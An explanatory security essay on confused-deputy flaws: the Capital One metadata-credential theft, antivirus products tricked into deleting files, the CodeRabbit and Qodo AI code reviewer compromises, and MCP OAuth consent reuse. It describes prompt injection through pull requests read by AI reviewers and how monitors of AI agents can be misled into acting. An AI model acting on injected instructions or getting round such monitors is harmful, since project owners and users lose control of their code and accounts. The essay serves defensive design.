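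## The Capital One breach: a firewall that could fetch credentials

In March 2019, an attacker copied data on about 106 million people from the American bank Capital One. She sent requests to a firewall that the bank used to protect its web servers, and obtained credentials that the bank had meant for the firewall. She didn't need an account anywhere, whereas an attacker who misuses a vendor's scanner at least has to sign up as a customer.

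### What the court papers describe

Capital One rented servers and storage from AWS. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), an FBI agent's sworn statement, begins with an email that a stranger sent to the bank on 17 July 2019. The email pointed to a file on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, that contained a server's address, three commands and a list of more than 700 of the bank's storage folders. Capital One tried the commands, and they worked. The first obtained credentials for a role with "WAF-Role" in its name, and the other two used that role to list the folders and copy data from them.

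A WAF, or web application firewall, inspects the requests coming in to a website and passes on those that look harmless. Martini says only that a mistake in the firewall's configuration let outside commands reach a server and run there. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes an August 2019 letter in which AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that the company believed the intruder had used server-side request forgery. In this attack, an outsider gets a server to send a request of the outsider's choosing, usually to something that only the server can reach. Here that was AWS's metadata service, which gives credentials to programs running on rented servers.

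The bank's logs show a first attempt on 12 March and copying on 22 March. They also show the firewall's role listing the storage folders, which it did not normally do. Nobody at the bank acted on this until the stranger's email arrived almost four months later.

Capital One says the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in the criminal case, puts the US figure at 98 million. Most of the data came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, so many of these people had never held a Capital One card. The intruder also got about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In January 2021 the bank found about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers were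 in the stolen files. The bank says the government believes it has recovered the data and has no evidence that anyone used it for fraud.

### Why the metadata service handed over the credentials

A program on a rented server often needs access to something else in the customer's account, such as a storage bucket. The metadata service lets developers provide that access without putting an access key in the code. The customer attaches a role to the server, and any program running there can get temporary credentials for that role from the service.

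The first version of the service decided who got the credentials by where the request came from. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the service has a special network address that only software on the server can reach. The customer chose that software, so AWS could treat any request from the server as the customer's own.

This assumption works for a program that sends only the requests its owner intended. But a firewall's job is to forward requests from strangers. If a badly configured firewall forwards one to the metadata service, the request comes from the customer's server, just like a legitimate one. The firewall is then a confused deputy. The outsider chooses the address, and the service accepts the request because it comes from the server, without requiring proof of where it started. The address corresponds to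 the file name in Hardy's story, and the firewall's location on the server corresponds to the licence.

Once the intruder had the credentials, she no longer needed the firewall as a deputy. Martini traces later requests to Tor and a commercial service, both of which hide their users' locations. AWS's storage service accepted the requests because the credentials were valid. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) bases part of its fraud case on this, arguing that by sending the commands she "implicitly represented" that they came from somebody with permission.

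### A role with too much access

The credentials got out because the metadata service couldn't tell who was requesting them. They gave access to fourteen years of card applications because of a separate fault, in the permissions Capital One had given the firewall's role. Schmidt called those permissions "likely broader than intended", and the logs support that. The role had accessed the data in one of the copied files only once between 1 January and 20 July 2019, on the day of the theft. If the firewall had needed that file for its work, it would presumably have opened it at some other time.

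With fewer permissions on the firewall's role, the same attack would still have obtained credentials from the metadata service, but they would have been of little use. Fixing only the metadata service would have left the firewall with access to the bank's customer data, which another flaw could have exposed.

### The penalty and the criminal case

On 6 August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for not properly assessing the risks before moving important systems to the cloud and for being slow to correct the deficiencies (OCC, 2020). Associated Press' *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) dates the failure to 2015 and adds that the bank's internal auditors missed "numerous weaknesses" in how it managed its cloud systems. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2020) includes the design of certain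 network security controls among the failings. The penalty therefore covered years of poor management as well as the weaknesses the theft exposed. The OCC gave the bank some credit for notifying customers and fixing the problems.

The FBI arrested Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, in July 2019. She had left Amazon more than two years before the thefts. She found her targets by scanning millions of public internet addresses for badly configured systems. According to the Ninth Circuit, she obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and took data from at least 30. She also used some victims' accounts to mine cryptocurrency at their expense.

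In June 2022 a jury convicted her of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. It acquitted her of access device fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The sentencing guideline range started at 14 years in prison and prosecutors asked for seven, but Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served, plus five years of probation. On 17 March 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that this sentence was unreasonably light and threw it out. Lasnik then imposed much the same sentence again, including three years of home confinement, and CyberScoop reports that he kept the original order to pay $40.7 million in restitution.

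### What version 2 of the metadata service checks

AWS released a second version of the metadata service in November 2019. It adds three obstacles for an attacker working through someone else's server.

The first is a session token, a secret value that lasts up to six hours and works only on the server where the session began. A program must now get a token before it can ask for credentials, and must include the token in every later request. It has to ask for the token with a PUT request, which web services use for storing things and browsers seldom send. AWS looked at other companies' firewalls and the ways customers misconfigure them, and found that the "vast majority" don't let PUT requests through. An outsider can't get a token through a firewall that forwards only ordinary page requests, and the service doesn't give out credentials without one.

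The design also uses headers, which are labelled fields sent with a web request. The token has to travel in a header, so an outsider who can choose only the address that a server contacts cannot supply it. AWS considered requiring a fixed header with no secret in it, but judged this weaker because many request-forgery flaws let the outsider set headers too. The service also refuses to issue a token if the request has a header called X-Forwarded-For, which proxies normally add to record the original caller's address when they pass requests between networks. This check is a simple use of provenance, since the header shows that the request started somewhere else. It would do little about a firewall like Capital One's, because many such firewalls work invisibly and add no headers, so AWS relies on the PUT request for those.

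The hop limit protects servers that a customer has accidentally set up to route network traffic for others. Every packet carries a counter, and each machine that forwards the packet reduces the counter by one. The machine that brings it to zero discards the packet. The packet containing the token starts at one by default, so it can reach a program on the same server but can't travel any further. The limit does not stop a firewall program that receives the token and sends a copy to an outsider, because the copy goes out in a new packet with its own counter.

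### What remains possible

Protection against the "vast majority" still leaves some firewalls and some flaws exploitable. If an outsider can choose the type of request, set its headers and read the replies, they can request a token through the server just as a legitimate program would. Version 2 makes this harder by requiring steps that few confused programs can be tricked into taking, but it still doesn't check on whose behalf a program is asking.

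The metadata service also doesn't distinguish between programs on the same server. Datadog's November 2026 report describes malicious code hidden in widely used software packages that looks for credentials in the metadata service. This code runs on the server, so it can request a token like any other program there.

Version 2 ties the token to the server, but the credentials that a program gets with the token can still work elsewhere. Customers can close this gap by allowing a server's role to be used only from a particular network, as *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) recommends. This restriction would have blocked the outside requests that copied Capital One's data. AWS also marks each set of credentials with the version of the metadata service that issued it, so a bucket's owner can reject any that came from version 1.

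### How many servers require it

Version 2 protects a server only if the customer turns off version 1, because an outsider can otherwise use version 1. AWS initially left both on by default to avoid breaking customers' existing software. InfoQ (2023) reported in November that new types of server would come with version 2 only, although customers could still enable version 1. AWS's *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2* warns that servers from before mid-2024 may still accept version 1.

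Adoption has been slow. In 2022, Datadog's *State of AWS Security* found that only 7% of servers required version 2. Datadog's figure rose to about a third by 2024, and Tafani-Dereeper put the share at half by 2025, with older servers lagging. Datadog's figures may overstate adoption if its customers look after their servers better than most companies do. The 2026 edition has no new count.

Attackers were still exploiting version 1 of the metadata service in March 2025, when a campaign described by BeyondMachines searched for websites on AWS with request-forgery flaws and used them to take credentials. Capital One had both exposed metadata and overly broad credentials in 2019, and Datadog's 2026 report says autonomous AI agents can now combine these weaknesses in intrusions that last several days.

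### Amazon and the senators

In October 2019, before version 2 came out, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to investigate Amazon. Their main charge, quoted in *Wyden and Warren to FTC* from Wyden's office, was that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that AWS was vulnerable to request forgery. A researcher had demonstrated the problem publicly in 2014. The senators also released an August 2018 email that, according to American Banker, appeared to alert Amazon to the flaw. They pointed out that Google had built in mandatory protection in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017. They argued that Amazon had kept selling a defective product and shared responsibility for the theft.

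Amazon called the letter "baseless" and a publicity attempt. It argued that Capital One had misconfigured its own firewall and given the role too much access. Amazon said request forgery was only one of several methods the intruder could have used after getting in, and Schmidt wrote that it "was not the primary factor". He added that AWS gave customers clear guidance on preventing such attacks, sold a firewall that could block them, and knew of no other "noteworthy" case among its customers. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but would not comment further.

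Amazon was right about the bank's mistakes, and the OCC's findings fit its account. Amazon's claim that the intruder had other options is harder to judge. If the firewall's fault let her run any command on the server, she could also have requested a token, and version 2 would not have stopped her. If the firewall only forwarded her requests, the metadata service turned a configuration mistake into a theft. Martini's wording, that commands could "reach and be executed by" the server, could describe either.

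Schmidt's statement about other customers now looks weak, given that Thompson obtained credentials from 200 or more organisations. Prosecutors describe the same method throughout, in which misconfigured firewalls gave access to credentials. Each of those customers had made a mistake, but a mistake that common is a good reason to change the service they all depend on, and only Amazon could do that. In announcing version 2, AWS listed misconfigured firewalls first among the problems it addresses, but insisted that version 1 was "fully secure". The senators had a stronger point about making protection mandatory, since Tafani-Dereeper found in 2025 that new servers still often accepted both versions by default.

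## Endpoint protection and AI code review: monitors that act on what they read

Capital One's firewall forwarded what it read, whereas antivirus software deletes files and an AI code reviewer may be able to rewrite the code it examines. Whoever supplies the files or code therefore has some influence over what gets deleted or rewritten. When a monitor watches an AI agent, much of what it reads comes from the agent.

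### Security software that deleted the wrong file

Endpoint protection products look for and remove malicious programs on laptops and servers. They include ordinary antivirus software and endpoint detection and response (EDR), which also helps security staff investigate an attack. Or Yair, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Next-Gen* that he was drawn to these products because they need high privileges to do their work, yet ordinary users still have "a certain amount of control over them". At Black Hat Europe in December 2022, he showed that an ordinary user could get several of them to delete files that the user had no permission to delete.

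TechRadar's *Antivirus software can be hijacked to wipe data* identifies the fault as a check-to-use gap. A product inspects a file, flags it as malicious and then deletes it, identifying it by its path (the chain of folder names that leads to it). But Windows lets ordinary users redirect one folder to another, so the path can lead to a different file by the time the product deletes it. The product then uses its own authority to delete a file that the user chose and that it never inspected.

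Windows' Controlled Folder Access feature protects listed folders against tampering, but SecurityWeek reports that it didn't help because security products have permission to delete files there. Tymshare's operating system similarly allowed the compiler's action because the compiler had a licence for it.

Yair tested 11 products, and six were vulnerable. eSecurity Planet lists them as Microsoft Defender, Defender for Endpoint, Trend Micro Apex One, Avast, AVG and SentinelOne's EDR. The attack failed against products from Palo Alto Networks, Cylance, CrowdStrike, McAfee and Bitdefender. SafeBreach told the affected makers in July and August 2022, and they released fixes before Yair's talk. Three CVE numbers, which identify publicly known flaws, cover all the vulnerable products except SentinelOne's.

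| Product | CVE number | Part with the flaw | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender, Defender for Endpoint | CVE-2022-37971 | Malware Protection Engine | Engine 1.1.19700.2 |
| Trend Micro Apex One | CVE-2022-45797 | Damage Cleanup Engine | Build 11136, or hotfix 202211 for the hosted version |
| Avast, AVG | CVE-2022-4173 | Malware removal | 22.10 |

Microsoft (2022) rated its flaw "important". An attacker could delete data and gain "specific limited SYSTEM privileges", but could not read anything confidential. SYSTEM is the account that Windows uses for its own most powerful services. Microsoft knew of no attacks. Trend Micro points out that an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. Its bulletin also announces a fix for a second flaw in the same cleanup component, which also let a user redirect a deletion. Another researcher, Abdelhamid Naceri,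 had reported that flaw. The CVE Program's *Avast and AVG Antivirus for Windows vulnerable to Privilege Escalation* (2022) dates the Avast and AVG flaw back to version 20.5.

The makers' notices list the fixed versions but not what the products now check before deleting something. In principle, the fix is to make sure the product deletes the same file it inspected, for instance by keeping a handle to it instead of looking up its path a second time. Switching to the user's authority, as Tymshare's compiler came to do, would be less useful here because antivirus software has to remove malicious files that the user can't delete.

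### Recording who redirected the folder

Microsoft later built a more general defence into Windows. Its *RedirectionGuard* (2025) describes a privileged service that empties its own temporary folder. If an ordinary user has replaced that folder with a junction, which redirects to another folder, the service may delete important system files instead. Before RedirectionGuard, programmers had to check every folder in the path around each file operation to prevent this.

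Microsoft considered letting users create a junction only if they could write to the folder it leads to. A similar rule had already worked for hard links, which give an existing file a second name, but this one would have broken too many legitimate uses of junctions. Instead, Windows now records the privilege level of whoever created or last changed a junction, and keeps that record where only administrators can alter it. A service with RedirectionGuard turned on uses this record of provenance to block junctions made by ordinary users.

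Junctions created before the feature existed have no label, and Windows trusts them. Each service must also opt in, and a service that accepts a complete path from a user gets no protection, because the user doesn't need a junction to misdirect it. In 2024 Microsoft published 42 CVEs for path redirection, and 32 of them depended on junctions that an attacker had created. Microsoft named three Windows services that had turned the protection on in test versions, and Defender was not among them.

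Another flaw of this type turned up in Defender in 2026, and this time attackers used it. The CVE Program's *Microsoft Defender Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) attributes CVE-2026-41091 to Defender following links improperly before it accesses a file. On 20 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)*, the flaw could give an attacker SYSTEM privileges, and CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 3 June to install the fix or stop using the product.

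In April a researcher had published working attacks on Defender, including one called RedSun. According to *Dangerous RedSun zero-day vulnerability discovered in Microsoft Defender*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's national computer emergency team, Defender sometimes restores a detected file to its original location, but it did not check that the folder still led there. An ordinary user could therefore make Defender write into a system folder. This is worse than a misdirected deletion, because someone who can write to system folders can replace the programs that Windows runs with full privileges.

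### How much CodeRabbit could reach

CodeRabbit uses AI models to review pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared project and that its maintainers can accept or reject. It posts comments on each request. In January 2025, Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security found a way into CodeRabbit's servers. He published the details that August, after the company had fixed the flaw.

Amiet (2025) explains in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* that the reviewer had write access to customers' code, issues, pull requests and commit statuses on GitHub. CodeRabbit's servers held one private key for the whole GitHub app. Anyone with that key could create temporary access tokens for any customer and use them to copy or change private code, or to replace the programs that a project offered for download.

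In his title, Amiet claims write access to a million repositories (a repository is a project's store of code). That number comes from CodeRabbit's website, and he says it probably includes projects on GitLab and on companies' own servers, where the GitHub key would not work. The app had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub, each covering at least one repository and often more, so the key gave write access to at least 80,000 repositories and perhaps several times that number. Amiet tried the key on only a few installations because he didn't want to disrupt the service.

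### Why a stranger's submission had the reviewer's authority

GitHub explains that when a GitHub app makes a request with a user's token, the request succeeds only if both the app and the user have permission. When the app uses its own installation token, GitHub considers only the app's permissions. The key that Amiet obtained produced installation tokens, so GitHub never checked what the person behind the request was allowed to do.

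The review itself made the attack possible, because CodeRabbit ran dozens of conventional analysis programs on the submitted code, and some of these can load extra code from the project under review. One of them, RuboCop, which checks Ruby programs, ran on a server that also held the app's private key, a database password and keys for several AI services. Code from a submission could therefore run with access to all of them, which is another example of ambient authority.

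Amiet used a free trial to review his own project, so he needed no access to anyone else's code. Once he had the key, he no longer needed the AI reviewer.

While the server was running Amiet's code, CodeRabbit's AI model posted a review comment that correctly warned of a critical security risk. The warning had no effect on the server, because reviewing the code included running it.

### Moving the tool into a sandbox

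CodeRabbit normally ran such tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program can't reach the rest of the system, but RuboCop ran outside it. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this an oversight. The company turned RuboCop off within an hour of Amiet's report, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours, and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. It found no other service running outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks that stop anyone from deploying one there.

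The statement's subheading reads "No customer data was accessed", but the text makes the more careful and better-supported claim that an investigation found no evidence of access.

In April 2025, between the fix and its disclosure, CodeRabbit's chief executive co-wrote *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs* (Giannini and Gill, 2025), an article about the company's use of Google's cloud. It describes the code under review as "by definition, untrusted" and names RuboCop among the tools for which sandboxing is especially critical. So the company knew to sandbox these tools but had still missed one. An automatic check on every deployment is a sensible response to that kind of mistake.

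Amiet thinks it is nearly impossible to prevent submitted code from running, because there are so many tools and they keep changing. He recommends assuming that the code will run and giving each tool only the information it needs, with no secrets and, where possible, no network access. A failure in the analysis then doesn't expose other customers.

*LLMs Behind Bars*, a later set of slides by CodeRabbit engineer Pai, describes the company's current design, in which the program that controls a review stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The company runs half a million sandboxes a day. Each takes about 0.7 seconds to start, a trivial delay in a review that lasts several minutes.

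The sandbox protects the key from submitted code but doesn't reduce what the key can do, and the app's permissions have grown since the incident. Amiet noted in 2025 that the damage was partly limited because CodeRabbit could not directly change workflows, the files that tell GitHub which programs to run automatically for a project. CodeRabbit now requires write access to workflows so that its agents can repair failed builds when a user asks. Customers who only want reviews must also grant this access, even though, according to CodeRabbit's documentation, an installation used only for reviews "never exercises this permission".

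Other AI reviewers had the same problem as CodeRabbit. In *How We Exploited Qodo*, Amiet (2026) reports that he could run code on the server of Qodo's GitHub app, from which an attacker could have gained write access to customers' repositories. He had also obtained an administrator key to Qodo's AWS account. He wrote in 2025 that some of the other vendors he contacted never replied and that their products were still vulnerable.

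### Reviewers for people you already trust

A sandbox also doesn't stop a model from following instructions in a pull request it reads. Anthropic warns in its documentation that *Claude Code Security Review*, a tool that looks for security flaws in pull requests, is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is suitable only for trusted submissions. It recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's pull request before any automatic process starts.

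OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* similarly advises project owners who run its coding agent on GitHub to limit who can start the agent, clean text from pull requests, look for hidden passages and keep the agent's privileges low. It says that, by default, only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and the agent gives up administrator rights on the machine where it runs.

This advice is reasonable, but it leaves a gap. A project most needs a security review when a submission comes from a stranger, and Anthropic's tool isn't meant to read those submissions until a maintainer has looked at them. The maintainer's approval establishes only that a trusted person started the review. A stranger still wrote the submission, and the model can't reliably detect that unless something labels the text's origin.

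OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* against the weaker approval setting, which requires approval only for first-time contributors. An attacker can become a known contributor by correcting a spelling mistake, then submit harmful code that runs without approval.

The check on who is trusted can also fail. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes a 2026 flaw in Anthropic's official tool for running its coding agent on GitHub, in which the permission check accepted untrusted content as if it came from a trusted source. In the worst case, an attacker could have put malicious code into the tool's own repository and, through it, reached the projects that use the tool. The article advises users to install the latest version and review the permissions they have granted.

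The closest thing to an official advisory on AI reviewers in 2026 seems to be a June post about that tool by Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub. Microsoft describes a pattern common to products from different vendors, in which the model reads some material from outsiders and the surrounding system acts on the model's output. In simple setups the model only posts comments, but in more advanced ones the same agent can edit files, commit the changes and open more pull requests.

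### Separating inspection from action

A monitor needs more authority to act on a problem than to report it. Anthropic's security reviewer requests read access to the code and permission to comment on pull requests. If a submission misleads it, the maintainers get a bad review. A reviewer that fixes code needs write access, so it can be misled into changing the project. Merging a change puts it into the version everyone uses. Similarly, antivirus software needs far less authority to recognise a malicious file than to delete one anywhere on the machine.

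This suggests dividing a monitor of AI agents into two programs. One reads everything the agent produces but cannot change anything. The other can act but accepts only a few kinds of request, such as "undo this change", and each request must identify the exact version that the first program inspected. Without that requirement, the second program would be another confused deputy, because it would carry out whatever the first program was misled into requesting.

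Even read-only access carries some risk. A monitor of a company's agents may see private code and customer records, so it should have no way to send them elsewhere. Its verdict can also give it authority. If a project merges every change that passes review, the reviewer is in effect doing the merging, even if its only formal permission is to report a result. Automatic approvers have this power by design. In a small example from CodeRabbit's documentation, when GitHub combines waiting pull requests into a new version for final testing, CodeRabbit reports success without repeating its review, so as not to hold up the queue.

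The main argument for letting monitors act is speed. Malicious software can do its damage within minutes, possibly at night when nobody is available to approve a response. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much harm automatic deletion prevents compared with blocking a file until a person has reviewed it. Blocking probably achieves most of the benefit, because a program that can't run does little damage. Blocking is also easier to undo, although RedSun shows that restoring a file needs as much care as deleting it.

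The case for automatic action is weak in code review. Giannini and Gill report that CodeRabbit's reviews often take 10 to 20 minutes, so another minute for a maintainer to accept a proposed fix adds little delay. A company could give the AI reviewer permission only to comment and let a programmer apply its suggestions under the programmer's own authority. This would be less convenient, particularly for teams that rely on automatic repairs to failed builds, but those teams could install a separate repair tool and limit it to the repositories that need it.

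Agents that operate live systems are harder to monitor because they can delete a database or send a payment before anyone reads a warning, so a monitor that only writes reports would be too slow. The monitor could instead be allowed only to pause the agent it watches. Someone who misled it could then stop the agent from working, which might be expensive, but would not gain the agent's access or the monitor's. Pausing is insufficient when the damage continues after the agent stops, for example when it has already released faulty software. The monitor may then need to restore the previous version at once, and its permission can be limited to that release.

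## Reused consent in the Model Context Protocol

The databases and payment systems that an agent can damage usually belong to other programs. The most common way for an agent to reach them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase in 2026.

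An MCP server offers tools, such as searching a calendar or refunding a payment. An MCP client, which is part of the application the agent runs in, gives the model a list of available tools and sends the model's tool calls to the server. Some servers run on the user's computer. Others run on the internet and need the user's permission to use their account at another company. They usually get it through OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account. MCP's security guidance warns that a confused deputy can arise when several clients share one OAuth permission.

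### How OAuth grants access

Suppose Maria wants a scheduling agent to read her calendar, but doesn't want to give it her password. In OAuth, the agent is the client, the application that requests access. It sends her browser to the calendar company's authorisation server, the service that grants access. She logs in and sees a consent screen, which names the client and lists the permissions it requests. If she agrees, the authorisation server sends her browser back to the client's return address with a short-lived code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a string it attaches to later requests. The calendar accepts the token in place of a password, but only for the permissions Maria granted.

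A client has to be registered with the authorisation server beforehand. The server gives each client an ID and keeps a list of the return addresses that may receive that client's codes. Developers traditionally register each application by hand, which doesn't suit MCP because any client may need to connect to any server. Slides from the IETF, which writes internet standards, give MCP as an example of a system where registration in advance is impossible. In 2025, MCP addressed this with dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself automatically and receives a new ID.

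OAuth leaves many of these choices to developers. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) calls it a toolbox and notes that, according to the OAuth specification itself, many implementations are likely to be incompatible.

### One client ID for many clients

Few companies let unknown clients register with their authorisation servers. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that 27 of the 660 servers it tested supported dynamic registration. Most companies would rather not change a login system that works, and open registration exposes them to spam and phishing.

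Many MCP developers therefore use a proxy. The proxy looks like an authorisation server to MCP clients, and it registers any client that requests registration. It connects to the outside service as one ordinary client, using a single ID that its developer registered by hand.

Authorisation servers often record which clients a user has approved and skip the consent screen the next time. When Maria first connects her scheduling agent, the calendar company records that she approved the proxy. If the proxy later passes on a request for a client she has never heard of, the request has the same user and client ID, so the company treats her earlier consent as covering it. The proxy then gives the unknown client access to her calendar. Obsidian Security found flaws of this kind in working products, where one click on a link could expose a user's account.

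The proxy is the confused deputy because it uses Maria's permission on behalf of a client she didn't approve. Example Corp had much the same problem before the external ID, but the calendar company gets no similar identifier for the clients behind the proxy.

PKCE, another binding in OAuth, doesn't help here. The client creates a one-time secret when it starts a request and must present that secret to exchange the code for a token, so someone who only intercepts the code can't use it. But the unknown client started the request itself, so it has the secret.

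### The four conditions

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that must all hold for a proxy to silently reuse consent, so removing any one of them prevents it.

| Condition | What happens without it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the outside service | Consent remembered for one MCP client doesn't match another client's ID | The outside service, by accepting separate registrations |
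| The proxy lets clients register themselves | The proxy refuses clients that its developer hasn't approved | The proxy's developer |
| The outside service remembers consent | The user sees a consent screen every time and can refuse | The outside service |
| The proxy doesn't ask for consent to each client | The proxy asks the user about the new client before contacting the outside service | The proxy's developer |

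If the calendar company asked Maria for consent every time, its screen would still name the proxy, and she might well agree because she knows and uses it. Separate client IDs would give the company the information it lacks, but the proxy's developer can't make another company accept them. The developer can close registration, but that would prevent people from connecting new clients freely, which is much of the reason for using MCP. The remaining option is to get consent for each client, which the protocol requires.

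### Asking about each client

A proxy must keep a record of the clients each user has approved and check that record before contacting the outside service. If the user hasn't approved a client, the proxy must show its own consent page listing the client's name, the permissions it requests and its return address. Because a client can register under a familiar name, the return address often better indicates who will receive access.

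The proxy must also reject any request whose return address doesn't exactly match the one the client registered. Under a looser rule, such as accepting any address that fits a pattern, the code could go to an address the user never saw.

A consent page can still fail if the proxy doesn't check who gave consent. The payments company Square had a consent page, but Obsidian Security found that nothing tied approval on that page to the later step in which Square's authorisation server connected an account. Someone else's approval could therefore count as the account holder's. This is a kind of check-to-use gap in which the person changes between the two steps.

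Under MCP's guidance, the proxy closes the gap by creating a random value and storing it for the user's browser session only after the user has approved the client. If the proxy stores the value earlier, the consent page gives no protection. When the outside service sends the browser back, the proxy checks that the same session still has that value. Each value works once and should expire quickly, for example after ten minutes. Proxies that use cookies for this must also restrict them to the proxy's exact web host, so that an outsider can't plant one through a weakness in another of the company's websites.

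Obsidian Security reported its findings to several companies in July and August 2025, and the companies fixed the flaws in late September. One of Square's fixes limited the return addresses that clients could register, but it didn't apply to clients that had already registered, so those remained a risk. AWS had a similar problem with old bucket policies after it corrected the new ones.

FastMCP, a Python toolkit for building MCP servers, has had two such flaws. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes one that affected servers using Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. Entra ID doesn't support dynamic registration, so the FastMCP server acted as the authorisation server itself. According to Snyk's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy') Affecting fastmcp package* (2025), version 2.13.0 fixed the flaw.

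The other flaw involved GitHub, which skips its consent page for clients a user has already approved. FastMCP didn't properly check the user's consent when GitHub's reply arrived, according to GitLab's *Missing Consent Verification in OAuth Proxy Callback Facilitates Confused Deputy Vulnerabilities* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) lists 3.2.0 as the corrected version. Both flaws were in shared code, so each could affect many servers whose developers had made no mistakes themselves.

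### A token for one service only

Consent for each client controls who can get a token, and MCP also limits where the token works. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants to use in a `resource` field, both when it asks for the user's approval and when it requests the token. An authorisation server that supports this field issues the token for that server alone, known as the token's audience. Every MCP server must check that it is the audience before accepting a token.

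Suppose Maria's employer runs two MCP servers, A for calendars and B for payroll, and one authorisation server issues tokens for both. Maria's client gets a token for A that allows reading. An intruder then breaks into A, finds the token and tries it on B.

| Check | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trusted authorisation server issue the token? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it still within its time limit? | Yes | Yes |
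| Does it allow reading? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this service the named recipient? | Yes | No, the token names A |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected with error 401 |

Only the recipient check has a different result at B. Without it, a break-in at the calendar service would also expose Maria's pay. The intruder can still use the token at A until it expires. Preventing that would also require tying the token to its holder.

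The authorisation server also has to name the exact recipient in the token. Clients must send the `resource` field even if the authorisation server ignores it, in which case the field gives no protection. According to GitLab's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026), FastMCP's proxy ignored the server the client had named and issued the token for a general base address. Servers that shared that address could then accept each other's tokens, even if each checked the recipient.

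### Why servers can't pass tokens on

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids token passthrough, in which a server requests data from an outside service using the token it received from the client. The server must instead get a separate token from the outside service's authorisation server.

If an MCP server forwards tokens to an outside service, each may rely on the other to check them. The outside service's logs can also show the wrong source for a request, which makes an incident harder to investigate. A client whose token works directly on the outside service can bypass the MCP server and any limits or monitoring there. Obsidian Security found one product, which it doesn't name, that forwarded tokens this way, so anyone who obtained a user's token could use it directly on the company's underlying service.

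Obsidian Security lists the ban among the reasons developers build proxies with a shared client ID, so a rule meant to prevent one confused deputy has encouraged another. The ban still seems right, because a developer can add a consent page to a proxy but can't control what happens to a token that works everywhere.

A server that holds its own tokens must use the right one for each caller. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers and classed 2,846 of them (46%) as insecure, because these servers either didn't check authorisation or reused an earlier authorisation without establishing who was now calling. For example, if one agent had connected a server to a user's account, the server might let any other program that could reach it use the same connection.

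The exact share is uncertain, because a breakdown in the same paper adds up to 3,160 insecure cases out of 5,714, or 55%. About 85% of the projects had 50 or fewer GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, so many may have few users. But the most popular projects were no more secure than the rest.

### From no login to metadata documents

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, required no authentication, since developers mainly used it to connect programs on one computer. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) traces how this changed. The March 2025 version adopted OAuth for remote servers and recommended dynamic registration. In June 2025 the protocol added the `resource` field and required servers to check that tokens were meant for them. Authorisation itself is still optional in the current version, so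 a server can follow the specification and let anybody in.

On 25 November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way to identify clients called the Client ID Metadata Document. The client's developer publishes a short file on the web that lists the client's name and return addresses, and the file's web address serves as the client ID. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorisation server fetches the file, checks that the ID in it matches the address exactly, and rejects any return address that the file doesn't list. The proposal behind this change bases trust on the client's web domain. An authorisation server can accept clients from any domain or only from those it trusts.

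The version of 28 July 2026 deprecates dynamic registration in favour of these metadata documents, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration can't be removed before July 2027. Until then it remains available for authorisation servers that don't support metadata documents. Proxies that offer it can still be confused deputies, according to the security guidance.

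Metadata documents help a proxy establish which client is making a request, but not whether Maria has approved that client, so they don't replace consent for each client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires separate consent only for "dynamically registered" clients. A proxy that accepts metadata documents from any domain should ask for her consent to those clients too, because the outside service can still identify only the proxy.

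The documents are also less useful for programs on a user's computer. These programs often use "localhost", the machine itself, as their return address, and another program on the machine can use the same address. Authorisation servers must therefore show the user where the code will go, and should add a warning if the client lists only local addresses.

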